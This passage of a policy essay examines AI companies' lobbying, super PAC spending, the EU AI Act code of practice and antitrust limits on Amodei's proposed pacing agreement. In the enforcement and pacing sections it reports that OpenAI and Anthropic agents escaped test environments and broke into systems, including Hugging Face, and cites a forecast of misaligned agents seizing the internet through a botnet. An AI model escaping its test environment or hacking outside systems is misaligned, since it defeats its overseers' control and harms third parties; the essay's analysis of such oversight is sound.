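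The revenue thresholds also leave out a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell. Such a laboratory might be a frontier developer's most dangerous rival in a race to AGI. A company that wanted the law to slow that rival would have asked for a threshold based on computing power or spending, as in SB 1047.

Compliance costs could still hurt a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, but they are probably a weak barrier to competition. A cost of $10 million a year would take 2 per cent of revenue from a developer with $500 million in sales, which could matter to a growing competitor with thin profits. Publishing a framework and reporting a few incidents probably costs far less than that.

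A more convincing reason for the companies' support is that they already did most of what the laws require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks by February 2025. SB 53 gave legal recognition to a practice they had adopted voluntarily, and a competitor without a framework would have to write one. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this motive a year before SB 53.

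The laws can therefore both protect small firms and suit large ones. A legal duty to keep publishing is still useful even if every covered company published voluntarily last year, because a company under financial pressure might otherwise stop. But a developer's support for a duty it already meets is little evidence that it would accept one that would delay a model.

### The two donor networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president,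 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but their donations had close ties to the company. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch. He also advised Brockman on his political spending, which Brockman said served OpenAI's mission.

Andreessen Horowitz's interest is less obvious, because the state laws exempt most of the start-ups it invests in. But it owns part of OpenAI, as CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports. It may also expect some of its start-ups to outgrow the exemptions, or fear that a narrow law will make a broader one easier to pass.

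Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) denied that the group's policies were for Anthropic's own benefit or would hold back smaller developers, arguing that transparency rules should cover only companies with the most powerful models. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that critics still accuse Anthropic of using regulation to hinder competitors.

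In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasised that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. This condition restricts the group less than it seems. Suppose the group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If Anthropic gives it $20 million for education, the group can move $20 million of the other donors' money from education to elections. This would raise its election budget from $30 million to $50 million without breaking the condition.

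It is unclear whether Public First Action did this, but CNA reported that it supports two committees that fund candidates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic's first donation was at most 25% of the total. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs, and that several employees gave a combined $2.15 million in one quarter. Super PACs can spend such donations on elections.

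NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compared the two networks shortly after the November elections, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

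Stan cites a tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending, across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker leaves out races for state office, which explains part of the difference. Both totals are small compared with the $166 million that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent and the more than $445 million that Musk spent.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method behind these committees to the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's super PAC collected a huge fund, used it against candidates who favoured rules the industry opposed, and gave money to potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed.

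Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge's count, based on federal records, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of their total primary spending. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The result is poor evidence that AI money wins elections, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Leading the Future also defeated an advocate of AI regulation, but the winner supported the same policy. The race may still have frightened legislators elsewhere, who now know that sponsoring an AI bill could attract an $8 million campaign against them.

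But the campaign also mobilised its opponents. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against this kind of spending. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but decided not to after OpenAI employees strongly objected, NDTV Profit reported. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

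Both networks then largely stayed out of close contests. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The main exception came in the last weeks, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler noted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

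Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners held safe seats, so it is hard to judge the group's influence on voters from their victories. Public First's results are nearly as hard to interpret. It helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House. Its help included $3 million for a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Wiener and Rutinel might have won without the money, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

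Donations did not reliably win agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Donations may still get donors a hearing, which is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one because blocking takes far fewer allies. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump can veto a bill.

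### OpenAI's coalition and its subpoenas

OpenAI has also funded a group that campaigns for regulation. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, responded by proposing a California ballot measure with similar protections. OpenAI proposed a competing measure, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint one. Several other advocacy groups complained that it would shield AI companies from liability.

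The sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition formed to support that effort, and OpenAI pledged it $10 million. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Some child-safety organisations that were asked to endorse its priorities said they had not known how closely OpenAI was involved, and at least two left after finding out.

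In Yandle's account, bootleggers and Baptists could support the same law without ever meeting. Here the company that stood to gain from a favourable rule was paying for the campaign, and it needed the credibility of people with no commercial interest. The coalition's priorities were vague and fairly uncontroversial, so it may have done no harm to children's safety, but it made it harder for legislators and campaigners to judge whose request they were hearing.

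In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of Musk's lawsuit over its plans to change from a nonprofit into a more conventional business. They included The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047. In October Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, revealed that OpenAI had demanded the group's communications about SB 53, and he accused the company of intimidation. Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief in the case on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

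OpenAI could reasonably ask about Musk's money after Encode had joined the case. Its demand for messages about a safety bill is much harder to justify, because they had little bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and staff time, and a small charity has far less of both than OpenAI. The episode fits power-seeking better than victory-seeking, since SB 53 would hardly have slowed OpenAI's research, but the company's critics threatened its influence over lawmakers. An overzealous legal team could also explain it.

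In June 2026 the Midas Project linked several fake social media accounts to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot. One account posed as an AI critic and shared memes promoting violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

### One national rule or many

Leading the Future's main goal is preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption have repeatedly failed to get it through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

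Lawsuits can change a law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before a judge had decided anything. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC says the agency has no power to do this.

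Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a bill in Congress that would override state laws for three years. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers developers above the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

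On 19 November Trahan proposed turning that limit on the states into a minimum standard, which states could exceed to protect the public more strictly. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, her revision would let a state impose a new 72-hour deadline, which the July version would prohibit. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him once Democrats control the House in January.

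The industry's argument for a single rulebook is mainly about cost. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued on 1 December that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a weak objection to California's and New York's frontier laws, which do not apply to small businesses, though it may be true of state laws on privacy or children's safety.

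Schruers also said that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach, and that preemption was not a goal in itself. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that Congress could provide consistency by adopting the strongest state protections nationally. This should be acceptable to companies that mainly want one set of rules, but those that mainly want weaker rules will still object. The FRONTIER Act could show which of these each company wants more, if companies have to choose between a strict national standard and the existing patchwork of state laws.

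### Weaker rules, familiar rules and binding ones

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and Leading the Future's campaign against Bores both served to weaken regulation. Power-seeking explains this well, because liability and outside enforcement reduce a company's control over its own business. Victory-seeking explains it less well, because SB 1047 would also have applied to OpenAI's American rivals, and in the race model a shared limit leaves every racer better off. OpenAI could answer that the limit would not bind China, which Kwon's letter presented as a rival. Someone who sincerely believed that state laws were a poor way to govern AI might also have opposed the bill, but would have had less reason to subpoena its sponsor.

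A company's support for the final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is consistent with any motive, since even a sincere company could reasonably see these laws as a useful start.

Anthropic has also asked for rules that would restrict it more than its current practice does. In 2024 it wanted California to act mainly after harm had occurred. By July 2026 it was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to verify safety claims, impose penalties, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The export restrictions in June had already shown Anthropic how such a power could hurt it. A company seeking only to preserve its influence would be unlikely to offer the government more control over its products, unless it expected a clear legal standard to protect it from arbitrary decisions.

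Anthropic's request for a legal power to block AI releases is consistent with both a desire to beat rivals and concern for the public. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because rivals would not stop, and a law that could stop every company would remove that problem. The request was also easy to make in July, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House wanted minimal regulation. In the new Congress, other companies may offer to accept the rest of a bill if this power is removed, and Anthropic's lobbyists would then have to decide whether to defend it.

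## The European code of practice that developers helped to draft

In July 2026 Anthropic asked American legislators to give the government power to block dangerous models. Similar powers took effect in the European Union (EU) on 2 August. The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But the Act describes developers' duties only in broad terms, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that the developers helped to draft.

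### From the Act to the code

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

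The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, over 300 times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act imposes the same duties on companies that don't sign, but they must persuade the regulator that their own methods meet them.

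Lawyers disagree about how much legal protection companies gain by signing the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a presumption that companies following the code comply with the law, while Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) says there is no such presumption. The Act supports the second reading, since it reserves that presumption for formal European standards. The code also creates no new legal duties, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes, so the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act.

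### Earlier lobbying on the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and developers lobbied over how it should treat general-purpose models. In a paper it gave EU officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023, when Altman was touring the world and calling for AI regulation.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. The French developer Mistral, which a former French digital minister advised, had lobbied against strict rules. A month later, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The companies had a second chance to influence those safeguards when the code was drafted.

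### Who drafted it and who had access

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, over two months after the Act's deadline.

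Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and that the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The reported list for these workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to participants, never received the minutes that officials had promised them. At the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote on one another's questions, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

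A few leading American companies had even better access near the end of the drafting. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reported that these companies had one-to-one meetings and were the only participants to see the latest text. Google had complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the full list of participants but not of the workshops.

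The Commission also hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and all three had ties to the industry. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies collected membership fees from large technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The National Academies' definition requires only a risk of undue influence, so the ties do amount to a conflict under that definition. But the conflict was probably mild, since the consultancies organised meetings and summarised submissions while the chairs decided the code's content.

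Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, relied partly on anonymous participants, and the Commission did not answer its questions before publication. Officials and the chairs publicly acknowledged the companies' role. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed provider workshops among their sources of feedback. In July 2025 they said they had drawn on providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, but her description is close to the critics' complaint.

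Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, offered a better defence. He said the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all, so the process could be seen as a compromise. Separate workshops also make sense if developers need to discuss confidential tests. That would justify removing secrets from the minutes, but not withholding the minutes altogether.

### What changed between the drafts

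The best evidence that lobbying changed the code concerns discrimination. The second draft required providers of advanced models to assess risks including large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for the discrimination assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. This is stronger evidence than the Senate hearings offered, because the companies' request and the change are both in writing.

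The chairs may still have had their own reasons, because they understood the Act's definition of systemic risk to cover dangers specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Google and Microsoft might therefore have won on the legal merits. But Dinah van der Geest, of the rights group Article 19, objected that the new wording left providers to decide which of these risks were foreseeable.

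The drafters also softened the copyright rules. An obligation to check the copyright status of other people's datasets became one to "make reasonable efforts" to get information about them, and a ban on uses that infringe copyright also became a duty to make reasonable efforts. An AI governance specialist who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and safety measures, but much less strongly than the copyright rules. Training data is essential both to a company's revenue and to its chances in the race, so we would expect this stronger resistance under either explanation of the companies' behaviour.

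### The final text and the developers' own policies

The final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, builds on the safety frameworks that developers had already published. How far it goes beyond them varies by subject.

| Subject | Developers' existing policies | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | Each company still sets them, but adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the regulator |
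| Outside testing | OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not have to | Independent evaluators get free access to released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Risk management | Most companies had no dedicated risk executive | An executive who does not run research or products should monitor risk |

The code changes least about how companies decide which risks are acceptable. A signatory must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike OpenAI's framework, this rule has no exception for cases where a rival is careless. But because each company writes its own criteria, it could reintroduce that exception by defining acceptable risk in comparison with what rivals have already released. The company would have to justify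 this definition to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the office could challenge it.

The code's terms on outside testing are more demanding than those in OpenAI's framework. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. However, companies choose the evaluators using criteria they write themselves, and they don't have to give evaluators access to a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

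The rule on risk management addresses a gap that Stelling and colleagues identified. It is a safe harbour, so a company that follows it meets the requirement, but other companies may divide the responsibilities differently.

The code does not require approval before release. A signatory must give the AI Office its full risk report by the day it launches the model. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days later if it has received a shorter one and believes the signatory is acting in good faith. The office can intervene, but it may not see the full evidence until customers are already using the model.

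### Who signed

The Commission lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. When it refused to sign the final version in July 2025, it said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta earned most of its money from advertising and let anyone download the parameters of its Llama models, so it had less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to reassure business customers buying access to a model. The code also expects companies to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which a developer cannot do once others have copies.

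xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach. It accepted the chapter closest to the safety framework it already had, and avoided the two that deal with training data and documentation. Google signed despite earlier doubts. Like Microsoft and Amazon, it sells AI services to European companies, so legal certainty is valuable to it.

Outsiders can infer little about a company's motives from its decision to sign, because the Act applies whether or not it signs and following the code is supposed to be the easier way to comply. The safety chapter does not apply to many of the smaller signatories, because they do not train models that are advanced enough. The chairs assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to update it or let providers contest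 it. Without such a change, newcomers would face rules designed for the companies that attended the workshops. Even then, the code lets small companies write less detailed reports, which reduces the risk that it raises rivals' costs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

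OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' summer break-ins before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both also supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

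Signing the code and cooperating early therefore did not protect the two companies from scrutiny. But the case may fail over whether the Act applies to models still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it does not. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that it does once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

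The code clearly covers development before release, and it asks signatories to report serious cyberattacks within five days of learning that their model was involved. But if the lawyers are right about the Act, the Commission could not fine OpenAI or Anthropic for breaking those promises. For models still in testing, the code would be little more enforceable than the companies' own frameworks.

The AI Office also has limited staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. In 2025 the chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. A small office depends more on what companies choose to tell it, so companies regain some of the influence they lost when independent experts wrote the code.

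### Participation compared with private lobbying

Drafting the code in a formal process reduced the companies' discretion, though it did not change what they stood to gain or lose. Developers could argue for a provision, but people without their commercial interest decided whether to include it. This arrangement is closer than a safety framework to Hauser's idea of companies as subjects of regulation, but it still falls short of it.

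The successive drafts also made influence easier to detect, because anyone with Google's and Microsoft's lobbying papers could compare them with the second and third drafts. But those papers were confidential, as was OpenAI's 2022 paper, which reached the public only because a magazine obtained it. The minutes of the provider workshops, where the companies had the best access, also stayed private.

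Companies can also refuse to sign a voluntary code, which gives them bargaining power they lack with an ordinary law. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The threat of refusal was limited, because non-signatories still have to obey the Act and the Commission may give a code general validity throughout the EU, under the provisions reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

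The companies still participate through the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code. The Commission publishes the taskforce's membership and rules of procedure. The code's chairs have recommended revising the safety chapter about every two years. Outsiders could judge the companies' influence on the next version much better if the Commission also published what each member asks for.

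## The proposal to slow down together, and antitrust law

The European Commission had independent experts draft its code of practice. The plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026 gave no such group a central role. He wanted frontier developers to agree among themselves, with the government's permission, on how fast AI should advance, an arrangement called a pacing agreement. In most industries, a deal between rivals to hold back their products is illegal because it harms their customers. Amodei argues that in AI such a deal would make customers and everyone else safer.

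### Three steps and a request

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of badly aligned agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that he did not explain how he arrived at that forecast.

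Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act on their own to any real extent. Studying them for longer would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His three-step plan does not call for stopping training.

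1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

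For the second step, Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or "at least enable" their discussions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it more bluntly as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A "safety conversation" could be a warning about a stolen password or a negotiation over how much computing power each company may use, and antitrust law treats the two very differently.

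The third step is a series of possible agreements with China, each more restrictive than the last. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists first a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then tests before release, and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The most restrictive agreement would be a full pause. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wanted to protect the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

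Amodei's precedent for the speed limit was SALT, the nuclear arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count the missiles SALT capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The objection also applies to a pact between American companies, and it explains why he put the evaluators first.

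### What the other companies agreed to

Some employees of the companies supported the idea before the chief executives did. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter asking for government support for the tools needed to pace development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

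Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but did not think the companies had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. Musk said "Dario is right". Miller describes the three men as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. They committed to little on speed, and no public statement included a rate of progress, a date or a penalty.

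President Trump was hostile to the proposal. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have answered that industry leaders seek regulation that bankrupts other companies.

In September, Amodei's second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law got in the way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, changed this to a step in which "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI", and most of the essay is about legislation. The September essay had already called regulation the most effective way to pace the industry, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. But it moves the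 decision about speed away from a meeting of competitors, which is what raises the legal problem.

### Why the law distrusts a promise to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether the companies could have got the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

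A developer that delays a model on its own does not break antitrust law. Neither do two developers that delay independently for the same reason, because they have made no agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a coordinated commitment as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

The second kind has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The parties settled without a trial. The carmakers had worked together on a public health problem, and the government complained that their cooperation had left the air dirtier. Amodei wants to slow a technology because it may be harmful, whereas the carmakers were accused of slowing one that reduced harm. But both cases involve rivals sparing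 one another the expense of competing to get ahead.

A more awkward precedent for Amodei is a 1978 Supreme Court decision about engineers. Their professional society had forbidden members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. Without deciding whether that was true, the court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous, and that such arguments should go to Congress. A developer could try to distinguish its case by arguing that a safer model is a better product, which is the kind of benefit courts count under the rule of reason. That argument works better when safety protects customers, such as a business whose own agents might delete its files, than when it protects strangers whom a rogue agent might attack, because the strangers are not buying anything.

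Companies can also defend a restriction as "ancillary", meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models, and each promises not to use what it learns to build a competing product. Neither would share its models without that promise, so a court would probably accept it. Now suppose they also promise not to train anything larger until the tests are finished. They could argue that the delay keeps the results from going out of date, but a judge would ask why the tests require both companies to stop. The defense does not cover a general limit on speed that isn't part of a joint project.

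The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, it limits their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the companies would owe $240 million under the act instead of $720 million. But the act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a partner's other research, and the whole purpose of an agreement to slow down is to restrict the companies' own research.

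Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advice. Neither agency can stop customers or states from suing, so only Congress could grant a waiver that reliably protected a pacing agreement.

### Warnings, tests and speed limits

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for developers to cooperate directly, from sharing reports of near-misses to pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal risk varies greatly among these options.

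| What competitors do together | Why it helps safety | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and threats to one another | Others can fix the same weakness | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Test one another's models | Outsiders notice what a company's own staff miss | Fairly low, though tests can reveal what a rival is about to sell |
| Pool computing power for safety research | Small developers can afford expensive tests | Moderate, and lower if they notify the government |
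| Write common safety standards | Every member has to meet a minimum | Depends on who votes and whom the standard shuts out |
| Agree on a pause or a maximum speed | Nobody loses ground by being careful | High |

AI developers already cooperate on some safety work. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members, when Felstead wrote, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though it has published few details. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. The two federal antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer that discovers how agents escape from a test environment can therefore tell its rivals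 with little antitrust risk and without a waiver.

The rules could still be clearer. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had stood since 2000. Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead thinks the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation even where the companies would win, and he favours new guidance and legislation. His argument is strong for cooperation on testing and incident reports but much weaker for agreements to slow down, which the companies' lawyers are right to worry about.

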